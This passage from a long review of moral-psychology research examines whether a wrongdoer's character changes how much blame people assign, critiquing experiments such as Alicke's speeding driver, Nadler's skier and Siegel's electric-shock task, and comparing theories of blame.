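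The researchers also chose pairs they expected to produce a reversal, so the results show that reversals happen but not how often. Uhlmann and colleagues mention a case with no reversal, in which people judged short selling (betting that a share price will fall) about as harshly as they judged the people who did it.

For a report on blame, the wording of the questions is a bigger limitation:

| Comparison | Question about the act | Question about the person |
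|---|---|---|
| Slur and punch | Whose act was more immoral? | Who has worse moral character? |
| Girlfriend and cat, judged together | Whose actions were more immoral? | Who is more sadistic, less empathic and so on? |
| Girlfriend and cat, judged separately | How blameworthy, immoral and deserving of punishment is the act? | How sadistic and cruel is he, and does he have normal feelings? |
| Chicken theft and sex with a chicken | Whose act was more immoral? Or: is the behaviour morally wrong? | Who has worse moral character? Or: does he have poor moral character? |

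Only one of these comparisons included a question about blame, and Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged the answers with ratings of immorality and deserved punishment. The combined rating was higher for the man who beat his girlfriend, although participants thought the other man was more cruel. This result counts against the idea that blame simply follows character. However, participants rated how blameworthy the *act* was, and character might have influenced their answers more if they had been asked how much blame the *man* deserved.

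*When Actions Speak Volumes* calls the slur the "less blameworthy" act, but participants said only that it was less immoral. People often give similar answers about blame and immorality, so this may be harmless, but it makes it look as if there is more evidence on blame than there is.

One result suggests that the two judgments are not fully separate. In their last study, Uhlmann and Zhu asked participants how much the man's behaviour revealed about him. They expected the answers to predict judgments of character better than judgments of the act, but the correlations were almost the same (0.56 and 0.51). People may condemn an act more when it reveals bad character, or people who strongly disapprove of something may give high ratings to every question about it. The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

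### Judging the person first

A second experiment in *When Actions Speak Volumes* tested whether a judgment of the person can change a later judgment of the act. It asked 249 American adults to compare stealing a car with privately defacing a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. Everyone chose which act was more immoral and which showed worse moral character, but half answered the question about the act first and half answered the question about character first. These are the percentages who chose defacing the picture:

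| | Act question first | Character question first |
|---|---|---|
| More immoral act | 37% | 51% |
| Worse moral character | 59% | 55% |

When participants judged the act first, most said the car theft was the worse act, but most then said that defacing the picture showed worse character. When they judged character first, the share calling the defacement the worse act rose by 14 points, and the difference between the two answers almost disappeared. Judging the act first had no comparable effect on the judgment of character.

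An obvious explanation is that people like to give consistent answers. Uhlmann and colleagues reply that a desire for consistency should also have affected the group that judged the act first. In that group, 63 percent called stealing the car the worse act, yet many of them then said that defacing the picture showed worse character. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the pressure to be consistent is equally strong whichever question comes first. Someone who has just called a man the worse person may find it odd to call his act the lesser wrong, but someone who has just called a theft the worse act can naturally say that a bigot is a worse person than the thief.

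The question about character may also have changed how participants understood the act. Defacing a picture one owns does trivial damage, but anyone asked what it shows about a person will think about the racism behind it, and may then see the act itself as an expression of racism. If so, people are still judging the act, but they notice more about it.

Either way, the experiment supports a weaker claim than the one the reversals undermine, namely that thinking about someone's character can make people judge an act more harshly, even when they know nothing else about the person. The effect was moderate, moving the group from a clear majority against the car thief to an almost even split in a choice that was already fairly close. The experiment also measured judgments of immorality, not blame.

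Uhlmann and colleagues infer that when people's judgments of an act and a person agree, as they did for short selling, the judgment of the person may have caused the judgment of the act. The order experiment shows that this is possible, but agreement alone is not evidence for it. If an act is clearly wrong and clearly reveals bad character, people would rate both the act and the person harshly even if neither judgment affected the other.

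A related worry is that participants who want to condemn a person will do so through whatever question they are asked. *Moral contamination* (2023) tested this in experiments on good deeds by people with bad histories. Some participants had space to add other thoughts, so they could criticise the person without rating the deed lower. The experiments gave no sign that participants were answering a different question from the one asked. Knowing someone's character can apparently affect how people judge an act even when they are judging the act and not the person.

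The order effect could matter for the Reddit forum, where commenters start with a question about the person. If they respond as these participants did, character may influence their view of the act more than it would if the poster asked, "Was this wrong?" The researchers didn't test that wording.

### Do the findings replicate?

Many of these samples were small, so it matters whether other laboratories get the same results. In *The pipeline project*, Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues (2016) report that twenty-five research groups in six countries repeated ten studies of moral judgment that Uhlmann and his collaborators had not yet published. Six tested the person-centred account, and the researchers wrote that failure to replicate many or most of those six would severely undermine the account.

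All six effects appeared again in the combined data. Four were robust:

- People judged a manager who mistreated only racial minorities to be a more blameworthy person than one who mistreated everybody.
- They thought badly of an animal rights activist who went hunting, even if they had no objection to hunting.
- They judged a company more harshly for airbrushing a model's skin than for hiring a model with perfect skin.
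- They thought a laboratory assistant who experimented on animals did more praiseworthy work than a pet groomer, but was a worse person.

The fifth effect is that people think worse of someone who leaves a full tip in pennies than of someone who leaves less money in notes. It was consistent in the United States but not elsewhere, and it reversed in the Netherlands. The sixth concerned a company that spends more on advertising its charitable donation than on the donation itself. People judged it more harshly than a company that gave nothing, but the difference was smaller than the original study suggested.

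Only the study of the laboratory assistant shows an act-person dissociation. *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects* (Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2016) includes the story used in the study. Karen gives mice tumours and then injects them with experimental cancer drugs, while Lisa shampoos wealthy customers' gerbils and ties bows on them. The original study had 79 participants and the replications had 3,016, so the reversal between act and person is very unlikely to be due to chance. Schweinsberg and colleagues call such dissociations the strongest evidence for the account. But this one is about praise, since neither woman does anything that participants had to blame her for.

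The study of the two managers comes closer to measuring blame. Participants thought the bigoted manager was more blameworthy, even though he harmed fewer people. But they were judging who was the more blameworthy *person*, which may be just another way of asking about character. Singling people out by race is also a different act from treating everyone badly, so the result doesn't show that his character outweighed what he did.

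Uhlmann's team picked laboratories where they expected the effects to appear, and many of the people running the replications became co-authors. That might have made them hope for success, but nearly all the analyses followed a plan registered in advance, and the data are public. The results look trustworthy for the effects tested. In *Morality is Personal*, Landy and Uhlmann (2018) call the findings that support the account highly replicable, which is fair for these six. The project did not include the studies of the slur, the cat, the chicken or the lifeboat, or the experiment on the order of questions.

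Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson (2020) later tested the account on helpful acts in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*. They wrote ten stories in which they varied how much someone helped and, separately, how or why. In one, a man volunteers at a soup kitchen for two or ten hours a week, either to contribute to his community or because a girl he likes works there. Across three studies in Sweden and the United States, helping about five times as much barely changed people's impressions of the helper. Those impressions were clearly worse when the helper had mixed motives, lacked emotion or made no personal sacrifice.

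This design compares consequences with signs of character more directly than the reversals do, because it varies the two independently. But participants gave their impressions of the helper, and signs of character should matter most in that kind of judgment. They also saw only one version of each story, so those who read about a man who volunteered two hours a week had no ten-hour volunteer to compare him with.

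## How much more blame does a worse person get for the same act?

The simplest way to measure how much character adds to blame is to tell the same story about a better and a worse person and compare how much blame each gets. It is hard to keep the rest of the story the same, because a detail that makes someone look bad often also changes why they acted or how dangerous the act seems. Some of the largest effects come from experiments with this problem.

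### The speeding driver

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from Alicke's *Culpable Causation* (1992), 174 psychology students read about John, who drives home at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone, hits another car and breaks its driver's collarbone and arm. Half read that John was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half read that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Alicke also varied what else contributed to the crash: oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or the other driver running a stop sign.

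The students rated John's responsibility from 0 to 10. His average rating was 6.10 when he was hiding the present and 6.98 when he was hiding the cocaine, a difference of 0.88. The other driver's behaviour made about four times as much difference. John's average was 4.13 when the other driver had run the stop sign, but about 7.75 when the other cause was the oil or the branch.

The cocaine had a more striking effect on how students explained the accident. When asked for its primary cause, 79 percent of those who read about the cocaine named John, compared with 49 percent of those who read about the present. Students also suggested how much money the injured driver should receive, but the only factor Alicke reports as affecting those sums is the other contributing cause.

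The driver has become a standard illustration of how character affects blame. In Religion Dispatches' interview *You’re Worse When You’re Hiding The Cocaine*, the psychologist David Pizarro says the facts of the two cases are the same and only the kind of person differs. But John's reason for speeding also differs, and Alicke himself calls the variable "motive". *Why Motive Matters*, a review of how people judge criminals' aims, also treats the experiment as evidence about motive. A reader could think a surprise for one's parents is a slightly better excuse for speeding than cocaine without having any opinion of John in general.

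Readers may also have filled in details that the story left out. *Blaming as a Social Process* (Nadler, 2012) suggests they may have pictured the John with the cocaine as high, more distracted, or driving faster than the stated speed. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, psychologists still disagree about whether dislike of John distorts people's judgment or people are drawing reasonable conclusions from very little information.

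Another experiment in Alicke's paper shows that motive can have a large effect. He had 112 students divide the blame for a chain of misfortunes among the people involved. In one story, Jack started the events that led a colleague to lose his job and eventually his marriage. Jack received 10 percent of the blame in the version Alicke labels as having a positive motive and 49 percent in the version with a negative one. An experiment on character therefore needs to keep motive constant.

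### Separating the person from the motive

*Moral Character, Motive, and the Psychology of Blame* (Nadler and McDonnell, 2012) reports three online experiments with American adults, each closer to doing this than the last. It measures effect size as the percentage of variation in people's ratings associated with which version of the story they read, and treats 1 percent as small, 6 percent as medium and 14 percent as large.

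| Story | What differs between versions | Participants | Share of variation in blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campfire reaches a man's trailer, and two pilots die fighting the fire | He keeps chemicals there for making methamphetamine, or fertilizer for his orchids | 188 | 27% |
| Oxygen tanks explode in a man's shed and kill a youth | He keeps them to help his football team cheat, for a healthcare business, or for his sick daughter | 195 | 16% |
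| A woman's dogs escape and kill a boy | She is a generous, sociable aunt, or a solitary one who watches trashy television | 182 | 4% |

Nadler and McDonnell acknowledge an obvious problem with the first story. Both versions describe the trailer's contents as "highly flammable", but people know that methamphetamine laboratories are dangerous and may have thought the owner should have expected a fire.

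The second story solves this by using the same oxygen tanks in every version. It also includes a neutral owner, a businessman, for comparison. Participants blamed the cheating coach more than the businessman and the father less, so bad character raised blame and good character lowered it. But the coach still has a worse reason for keeping the tanks, so the experiment has the same problem as the one about the driver.

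The third story is the only one in which the woman's character is unrelated to the danger. The unpleasant version of Sara rarely sees her nieces, keeps to herself, smokes and eats junk food. None of this explains why she has dogs or why they got out. Participants rated her moral character lower than the pleasant version's (2.61 against 4.40 on a 7-point scale) and held her more responsible for the boy's death. The 4 percent in the table comes from an average of their ratings of blame, responsibility and how negatively she should be judged.

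The drop from 27 to 4 percent is what we would expect if motive and danger had produced much of the effect in the first two experiments, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the three stories differ in many other ways. A meth cook is also a more extreme character than someone who neglects her nieces, so the first experiment may have produced a bigger effect simply because the people it compared differed more in character.

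In the first experiment, participants also judged the pilot who had caused the fatal collision by flying the wrong way. They blamed him less when the trailer was a drug laboratory, although he had made the same mistake. People seem to have divided a fixed amount of blame between the two men, so they blamed the pilot less when they blamed the owner more. A forum reader choosing between the narrator and the other side might do the same, and would then blame one person less because the other had a bad character.

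### The reckless skier

In a later experiment with 194 adults, Nadler compared the effects of character and mental state on blame. Nathan, who works on a ski lift, skis down the mountain too fast, loses control and kills another skier. In one version, he is a punctual, hard-working employee who volunteers at an animal shelter and helps with his family's business. In the other, he arrives late, leaves his post and spends his summers watching television. Nadler also varied whether Nathan felt confident that he could avoid people or knew that he might hit someone and didn't care.

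She combined ratings of responsibility, blame and negative judgment into one score from 1 to 7. The worse character raised that score by about 1.0 point, and knowing the risk raised it by about 1.2. Character accounted for 12 percent of the variation and awareness for 17 percent. Character made a larger difference when Nathan hadn't recognised the risk.

Nathan's bad character consists only of being unreliable at work and unhelpful at home, yet it made nearly as much difference as whether he knew that he might hurt someone. But some of the apparent effect of awareness may be an effect of character, because "he didn't care" describes Nathan's attitude to other people as well as his awareness of the risk.

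In the story of the dogs, character had a larger effect than awareness. Whether Sara knew that her dogs were badly behaved accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation in responsibility ratings. Nadler and McDonnell report a p-value of .08 for this effect, which would make it inconclusive, but their test statistic implies about .04. However, both versions of the story mention that the dogs had already cornered two children, so participants may have thought Sara should have known about the danger whether or not she did.

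Nadler then gave both versions of Nathan to 48 new participants and reports that the differences disappeared. She concludes that people don't deliberately use character when they assign responsibility, because they treat both versions alike when they can see that only his character differs.

The follow-up is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each participant judged both men, so the sensitive test is to compare each participant's two ratings. Nadler's reported degrees of freedom, which reflect how many independent answers a test assumes, add up to 91. That is about right for 96 ratings from separate people, but roughly twice what 48 pairs would give. The tests therefore seem to have ignored the pairing, which would make a small difference hard to detect. The average was still higher for the bad Nathan in all eight comparisons of causation, intention, foreseeability and punishment, by 0.12 to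 0.42 points. The effect evidently shrank a great deal but may not have disappeared.

Like Nadler's original participants, most people who read about a quarrel see only one version of the person involved. Someone reading about Nora's late arrival can't compare her with a more considerate person who was just as late, so nothing prompts them to check whether they are being even-handed.

### Unlikeable people and accidents

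An earlier experiment by Alicke, which Nadler summarises, varied a man's character by describing how he had behaved on other occasions. The man, Jack, pushes someone during an argument, and that person is seriously injured. Participants blamed Jack more if he had previously driven past a stranded motorist, refused a worker time off and made an excuse not to volunteer at a homeless shelter than if he had helped in all three cases.

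This method can inflate the result if the question is too broad. Alicke and Zell (2009) found that people blamed an unlikeable person more than a likeable one in a story in which a woman gets injured. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review article, objects that Alicke and Zell asked how blameworthy the person was in general. The unlikeable person had also done things such as lying and being rude, and participants may have counted those against him. If so, their answers would show only that people blame someone more for doing more bad things. Nadler avoided this problem by asking about Nathan's role in the death.

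Being unlikeable is also different from being immoral, since a cold person can be honest. Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Agents’ moral character shapes people’s moral evaluations of accidental harm transgressions*, varied morality and warmth separately in an online experiment where 337 people judged someone who had caused harm by accident. As the title indicates, moral character affected participants' judgments. Kupfer and colleagues cite this study, along with work by Alicke and Zell and by Nadler and McDonnell, as evidence that a person's character changes how others perceive that person's mental state.

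Some information about a person affects only some readers. In *Assigning Punishment*, Albrecht and Nadler (2022) gave people in Minnesota realistic news stories about drivers who had killed someone. Readers recommended more punishment when the story included morally charged conduct, in this case drunk driving. When the story gave the driver's immigration status instead, some readers recommended a middling punishment and others a harsher one, and political ideology strongly influenced which they chose. Immigration status isn't a trait in the sense used here, but the split is a reason to be careful with averages. A small average effect can come from a minority who react strongly while everyone else ignores the information.

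### Previous convictions

Nadler reviews experiments on one type of character information, a criminal record. People acting as jurors were more likely to convict a defendant if they learned that he had previous convictions. The effect was strongest when the earlier crimes were serious or resembled the current charge. In one of these experiments, by Wissler and Saks, the conviction rate was highest when the previous conviction was for the same offence.

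Eisenberg and Hans found a similar pattern in more than 300 real criminal trials. Where the evidence was weak, juries that had learned of a defendant's criminal record were more likely to convict. The records weren't assigned at random, so these defendants may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the verdict.

These studies are often cited alongside the ones about John and Nathan, but jurors have to decide whether the defendant did it, while participants in the blame experiments know who did it and decide only how harshly to judge him. A burglar's record may seem relevant to whether he committed another burglary, which would explain why similar convictions matter most. If jurors were simply punishing bad people, one would expect an unrelated conviction of equal seriousness to hurt the defendant's case as much.

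### Character measured in electric shocks

*Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) varied both a person's character and how much harm that person chose to do, and measured the effects of both on the same scale. None of the experiments described so far varied both.

In two studies of 40 people each, participants watched a series of choices in which somebody could earn more money by giving a stranger more painful electric shocks. They rated each choice from 0 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy). The situation was more real to them than a written story because they had felt the shocks themselves. In the first study, they knew they might be shocked because of another participant's decisions, and in the second, they had just made such decisions themselves.

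Participants believed that they were judging earlier participants, but the researchers had generated the choices with a formula. Each simulated person, or agent, decided whether to switch from a default option according to:

V = Δm − κ·Δs

Here Δm is the extra money from switching, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is how many pounds the agent thinks it worth giving up to spare the stranger one shock. An agent switches when V is positive. For the good agents κ was 1, so they would add a shock only for more than £1. For the bad agents it was about 0.14, so 14 pence was nearly enough. (The paper elsewhere gives £2.43 and £0.40 per shock, which may be averages from the choices the agents made.)

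Participants had to infer from the agents' choices which agents were good, and they did. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the bad agents' kindness at 0.33 and the good agents' at 0.73 in the first study, and at 0.45 and 0.75 in the second.

Siegel and colleagues had participants judge a good agent and a bad agent who faced the same options and made the same choice about two-thirds of the time. For those matching choices, participants judged the bad agent slightly more harshly. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the first study (F = 3.3, p = .076) and was significant in the second (F = 5.8, p = .021). F, which compares the size of an effect with the unexplained variation, was much higher for the difference between harmful and helpful choices, at 551.9 in the first study and 70.4 in the second.

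With 40 participants, F/(F + 39) converts each of these values into the effect's share of the variation left after removing the other effects. For character, this share is 8 percent in the first study and 13 percent in the second, while for harming or helping it is 93 and 64 percent. The comparison is rough because the figures for character come from the identical choices and the figures for harming or helping come from all the choices. The percentages also can't be compared with Nadler's, because asking each person for many ratings removes much of the ordinary disagreement between people.

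Siegel and colleagues also fitted an equation that estimates how far each feature of a choice moved the rating. Dividing the estimate for character by the estimate for one shock gives the value of character in shocks:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Good instead of bad character | 0.077 | 0.093 |
| One shock, all choices | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Character in shocks | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| One shock, harmful choices only | 0.031 | 0.029 |
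| Character in shocks | 2.5 | 3.2 |

By this calculation, having a bad character adds about as much blame as giving the stranger another 2.5 to 5 shocks. That is a substantial amount, because the two options in any choice differed by at most nine shocks.

It is still only a rough guide. The lower estimates divide the effect of character across all the choices by the effect of shocks in the harmful ones, because the paper's text doesn't give the effect of character on harmful choices alone. It is also unclear how the shocks entered the main equation, because the paper describes the variable as an absolute difference but elsewhere allows for positive or negative differences.

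This matters because the equation allows the effect of character to change with the size of the stakes. If the variables were absolute differences, 0.077 is the effect for a hypothetical choice that changes neither pain nor money. In the first study, the effect falls by 0.004 for each shock and 0.010 for each pound. For a choice with five shocks and five pounds, it would be 0.077 − 0.020 − 0.050 = 0.007, which is close to zero. The modest difference in blame between agents who made identical choices is another reason not to rely too heavily on the larger figure.

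### Why there is no single exchange rate

The consequences of a choice also mattered more when a bad agent made it. For harmful choices, each additional shock lowered the rating by 0.031 for a bad agent and 0.020 for a good one in the first study, and by 0.029 and 0.006 in the second. These figures assume that the equation's estimate for one shock describes the bad agents and that a separate term gives the difference for good agents, as appears to be the case.

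The effect of character therefore depends on the act, as in the version of Nora's table where rudeness added more blame the later she was. This makes the conversion into shocks unstable. With the good agents' figures, the second study's estimate becomes 0.093/0.006, or about 16 shocks, more shocks than any of the choices involved.

In this experiment, bad character added more than a fixed penalty because it also changed how much the details of a choice affected participants' judgments, sometimes in the bad agent's favor. When an agent made a helpful choice, participants gave more additional credit for each shock spared the stranger if the agent was bad. A large profit also excused harm more for bad agents. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people pay closer attention to everything a threatening person does.

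Among harmful choices, actively causing the harm by pressing a key also lowered the rating, by 0.060 in the first study and 0.046 in the second, compared with letting the same harm happen. The agent's character did not change the size of this difference. The main estimates for character are larger, though they have the problems already described.

The number of shocks also reflects intent as well as consequences, because the agents knew how many shocks each option would deliver. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants were reacting to the pain or to the agent's willingness to inflict it. To separate the two, they propose having chance decide whether an agent's choice takes effect.

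Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe another experiment with this task, in which extra pain again increased blame and extra profit reduced it. The weight that judges gave to each depended on how reluctant they themselves were to hurt somebody for money.

### What the sizes say about the weight claim

The weight claim is that changing the trait affects blame more than changing the act does. Nadler's skier study and the dog story can't test this, because in every version the person does the same thing and somebody dies. They show that character can affect blame about as much as awareness of a risk does, but awareness is a mental state rather than part of the act. The driver experiment did vary the circumstances of the crash, and these had about four times the effect of the cocaine. But those circumstances were the state of the road or what somebody else did,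 and the cocaine changed John's motive as well as his apparent character.

The shock experiment counts against the general claim that character drives blame more than acts do. Multiplying the effect of one shock on harmful choices by nine, the largest difference available in the experiment, gives 0.28 in the first study and 0.26 in the second, about three times the main estimate for character. The difference between harming and helping exceeded the difference between identical choices by good and bad agents by an even larger factor.

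The result would have looked different if the acts had been more alike. For harmful choices, one extra shock changed the rating less than half as much as bad character did. An experimenter who compared only choices one shock apart could therefore have reported that character outweighed the act. The two invented experiments about Nora's lateness had the same problem.

Character may therefore determine who gets more blame when two people have done similar things, even though it matters less than the act when the acts differ more widely. Many everyday quarrels may involve such similar acts. But participants in these two studies didn't judge quarrels, and they learned about each agent's character by watching about thirty of that agent's choices. Someone reading about Nora may have only the word "rude" and one spoiled dinner to judge her by.

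## Why does character change blame?

Suppose Nora promises to drive Sam to the airport but never comes, and he misses his flight. The story might also describe her as rude, or as untidy. Psychologists broadly agree that calling her rude will make some readers blame her more, but they disagree about why. Readers may dislike her and look for grounds to condemn her, they may guess that she stayed at home on purpose, or they may simply hold her rudeness against her. Calling her untidy instead helps to separate these explanations, because untidiness is unflattering but is weak evidence of whether someone keeps promises.

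### Dislike first, reasons afterwards

Alicke, who devised the story of the speeding driver, later built a general theory around results of that kind. According to *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000), people decide how much to blame someone by judging how much control she had over a harmful event. They consider how freely she chose her behaviour, how far the behaviour caused the harm, and how far she wanted and foresaw the harm.

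A careful judge would consider the same things. But Alicke thinks that people also react to everything they learn with quick feelings of approval or dislike that they are only partly aware of. They react even to facts that have no bearing on control, such as a person's reputation or race. Dislike puts them in a frame of mind he calls blame validation, in which they may see more control than the evidence supports, accept weaker evidence than usual, or look for evidence against the person. A reader who dislikes Nora might feel sure that she remembered the promise and dismiss the news that her car wouldn't start.

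Alicke also allows that dislike can raise blame directly, without changing how people see the evidence, though he admits that few experiments had shown this. In one of them, a homeowner shoots a man he takes for a burglar. Some participants read that the dead man was a violent criminal, and others that he was the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter. Those who read about the boyfriend blamed the homeowner more, and gave more causal weight to his bad mood and the two beers he had drunk. But these causal ratings did not account for the extra blame, so Alicke infers that participants blamed the homeowner first and then adjusted their view of the causes to match.

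Another experiment tested whether people look for evidence that supports their blame. In its scenario, a subway passenger shoots one of four teenagers who have asked him for money. Participants could read statements from three of four witnesses, two of whom favoured the prosecution. Of those told that the teenagers were star athletes collecting for their team, 75 percent chose to read more of the prosecution's side, compared with 40 percent of those told that they were gang members.

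Both experiments changed the victim, not the character of the person participants were judging. They also allow a less cynical reading, because someone who learns that a passenger has shot a harmless athlete has good reason to want to hear the case against the passenger.

In his culpable control model, Alicke expects dislike to have less influence on blame when the evidence is clear. If Nora had a seizure on the way to the car, he would expect even readers who strongly dislike her to excuse her.

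### Blame as a series of questions

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, give character a more modest role. Their path model sets out what a reader has to settle before blaming anyone, normally in this order:

1. Did something happen that violates a norm? Sam had a promise of a lift and didn't get one.
2. Did a person cause it? If a landslide closed the road, the reader may feel sorry for Sam but has nobody to blame.
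3. Did she do it on purpose?
4. If so, what were her reasons? She deserves little blame if she was taking an injured neighbour to hospital, and a lot if she preferred to stay in bed.
5. If not, should she have prevented it, and could she have? Her promise means that she should have. If she overslept, she could have set an alarm, but if she collapsed, there was nothing she could do.

The reader takes either step 4 or step 5, depending on the answer to step 3. The steps don't have to be slow or conscious, and the reader can sometimes complete several at once. For example, a reader who learns of a school shooting takes for granted that the gunman acted intentionally.

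Malle and colleagues also argue that people generally know what they base their blame on, because others can ask them to justify it. Someone can say "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but "she's to blame, I can't tell you why" sounds unacceptable. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the model, adds that blaming people has drawbacks, so communities set standards of evidence for it.

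None of the five questions is about character. On the mental-state account, a trait matters only as a clue to the answers. If the narrator doesn't explain Nora's absence, "rude" makes it more likely that she couldn't be bothered to come. "Untidy" might suggest that she lost track of the date. That would move the reader from step 4 to step 5 and could even lower blame, unless the reader thinks an untidy person should write dates down.

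Many results that seem to come from dislike could instead come from reasonable inferences about motive. In one of the experiments by Alicke and Zell, a man sees a brother comforting his sister, mistakes it for an attack, and accidentally punches the sister in the fight that follows. In the version that makes the man unlikeable, he had been rude to a policeman and mean to a friend earlier that day. Malle and colleagues ask which version of the man is more likely to have made an honest mistake. A reader who suspects the unlikeable man of wanting a fight is inferring his motive. In *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, Murray, O'Neill and colleagues cite Royzman and Hagan (2017) as raising the same problem for experiments on character in general.

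The same reasoning may explain why the reckless skier's character mattered less in Nadler's follow-up, where each participant judged both versions of him. Malle and colleagues suggest that participants learned from the comparison that character probably didn't cause the death, since two very different men caused the same death by the same reckless skiing.

Another argument from Malle and colleagues is less convincing. In the story of the exploding oxygen tanks, people assigned less blame when there was a good reason for keeping the tanks and more when the reason was bad. Malle and colleagues say this is inconsistent with a desire to blame. But Alicke's theory covers liking as well as dislike, and he expects people who approve of someone's behaviour to exaggerate whatever excuses it.

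Malle and colleagues also propose a way to tell the two theories apart. Dislike should raise every judgment that contributes to blame, whereas an inference should change only the judgments for which the trait is evidence. In Nadler and McDonnell's experiments, character affected participants' judgments about mental states but not about causation, which supports the path model. In Alicke's own driving story, however, the cocaine changed what people named as the main cause. Malle and colleagues reply, much as Nadler did, that participants may have assumed details about how the driver was driving. That may be right, but unless experimenters measure these assumptions, researchers can use the same reply to explain away almost any result.

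Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a response to the path model, that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other repeatedly. A reader might blame Nora a little, think of ways she could have got Sam to the airport, and then blame her more. If so, the two sides may also be wrong to argue about which judgment comes first.

### Blaming someone for the kind of person they are

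On the person-centred account, bad character adds blame even when readers know everything relevant about the act. According to Murray and colleagues, Rai (2017) holds the strongest version of this view, predicting that a bad trait makes moral judgments harsher even if it had no effect on what happened. If so, Nora's untidiness should make readers blame her more for the missed flight.

Other supporters of the account may not have to accept this. Uhlmann and colleagues think people care most about integrity and empathy, and an untidy bedroom is poor evidence that someone lacks either.

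Murray and colleagues propose a compromise, the two-channel account. On this account, character helps people work out what someone intended, as the mental-state account says. It also affects blame directly, but only if the wrongdoing displays the trait. When a dishonest man steals ice cream, the theft displays his dishonesty, while people can see an honest man's theft as a lapse. Like Uhlmann and colleagues, they draw on Hume here.

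They explain the need for relevance by the purposes of blame. Blame can be a protest against an act or a sign that somebody is worth avoiding, but between people who expect to keep living together, it is often also a demand to change. That demand is easier to make with an example. Sam can use the missed flight to tell Nora that she should treat her friends better, but it would be strange to use it to tell her to tidy her room.

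To see where the accounts disagree, suppose that in some versions the narrator explains Nora's absence: she remembered the promise and was free, but didn't feel like getting up. This is what each account predicts will happen to blame when the narrator adds a trait:

| | "Rude", no explanation | "Rude", explanation given | "Untidy", explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable control | Rises | Rises less | Rises slightly, if readers dislike untidy people |
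| Person-centred, in Rai's version | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Mental-state | Rises | No change | No change |
| Two-channel | Rises | Rises | No change |

All four accounts predict that the word "rude" will raise blame when Nora's reason is not given, so an experiment that leaves out the reason cannot distinguish between them. Many experiments on character and blame leave it out.

The table also depends on readers seeing a connection between rudeness and breaking promises. Someone who takes "rude" to mean bad table manners may see none. "Unreliable" would be a safer word for an experiment, although it comes close to describing what Nora did.

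### Coerced killers and clearer stories

Murray and colleagues cite an experiment on coercion as apparent support for the person-centred account. In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) had students read about Bill, who has learned that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize their plane and order Bill to shoot Frank. In one version, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and shoots him without reluctance. In the other, he has decided not to stand in the couple's way and is horrified as he shoots.

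The researchers also varied how strongly the hijackers forced him. The most extreme version involves a drug that makes Bill's arm obey them while he looks on, feeling like a puppet. Students rated his responsibility for the death on a 7-point scale:

| | Had a chance to resist | Machine guns pointed at him | Drug controlled his arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
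| Did not want to | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

The students held Bill more responsible when he wanted Frank dead, and the effect also appeared in a combined score that included blame, guilt and wrongness. This is hard to explain with the path model. A man whose arm moves by itself can't prevent anything, so under that model his wishes should make no difference.

This result is weaker evidence about character. The two versions of Bill differ in a mental state, his desire after a particular betrayal, and the story gives no sign that he is violent in general. The result suggests that people hold a wish against someone even when it didn't cause the act. Neither the path model nor the person-centred account was designed to explain this.

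The figures for the drug are also uncertain. Only 48 students took part in that experiment, about eight for each of its six versions. Some may not have fully accepted that the drug was irresistible, even though the researchers told them to. When other students rated how free the drugged Bill was to act differently, their average was 1.98, a little above the bottom of the scale.

Sytsma (2019), in *The Character of Causation*, tested how character affects judgments of causation rather than blame. Information about someone's character had no effect of its own on how far people saw them as the cause of an outcome. Where it did seem to matter, it was because people inferred other things from it. In one scenario, they used it to guess whether a woman knew what would happen and whether she wanted it to.

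According to Murray and colleagues, Sytsma found a similar pattern for blame in a later paper. Character predicted blame for an ambiguous event, but the effect disappeared once the story made the person's motives and intentions clear, as the mental-state account predicts. Culpable control also predicts a weaker effect when the story is clear, so the result is more of a problem for Rai and the two-channel account, provided the trait was relevant to the event.

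Malle and colleagues describe four studies by Monroe and Malle of how people revise their judgments. Participants judged someone on limited information, then learned something new about the person's intention or reasons, or about whether the person could have prevented the event. They softened harsh first judgments after hearing an excuse about as much as they hardened mild ones after hearing something damning. If people wanted to blame, they should have revised the harsh judgments less. Participants also ended up, on average, assigning the same amount of blame as a comparison group that had received all the information at once.

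This is good evidence that people can revise blame fairly. But the new facts were explicit, and Alicke expects little bias in that situation. The studies also left out character, so they cannot show whether people would be as fair about a fact such as Nora's rudeness.

### Learning about character afterwards

Murray and colleagues applied the method of asking for a second judgment to character. In their first experiment, 151 people read about Jim, who either took his roommate Bob's ice cream or spoiled a television show for him. The story made clear whether Jim did it by accident or on purpose and with a motive. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much Bob should blame him.

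Participants then learned that Jim had either a vice connected with what he had done, such as dishonesty, or the matching virtue. They could revise their blame on a scale from −3 (less blameworthy) to 3 (more blameworthy). The mental-state account predicts no revision, because the story had already made clear what Jim intended.

On average, participants raised their blame by 1.76 points after learning of a vice and lowered it by 0.52 after learning of a virtue. Whether they learned of a vice or a virtue accounted for 53 percent of the variation left after removing the other effects. Their ratings of how intentional Jim's behaviour was did not explain these changes.

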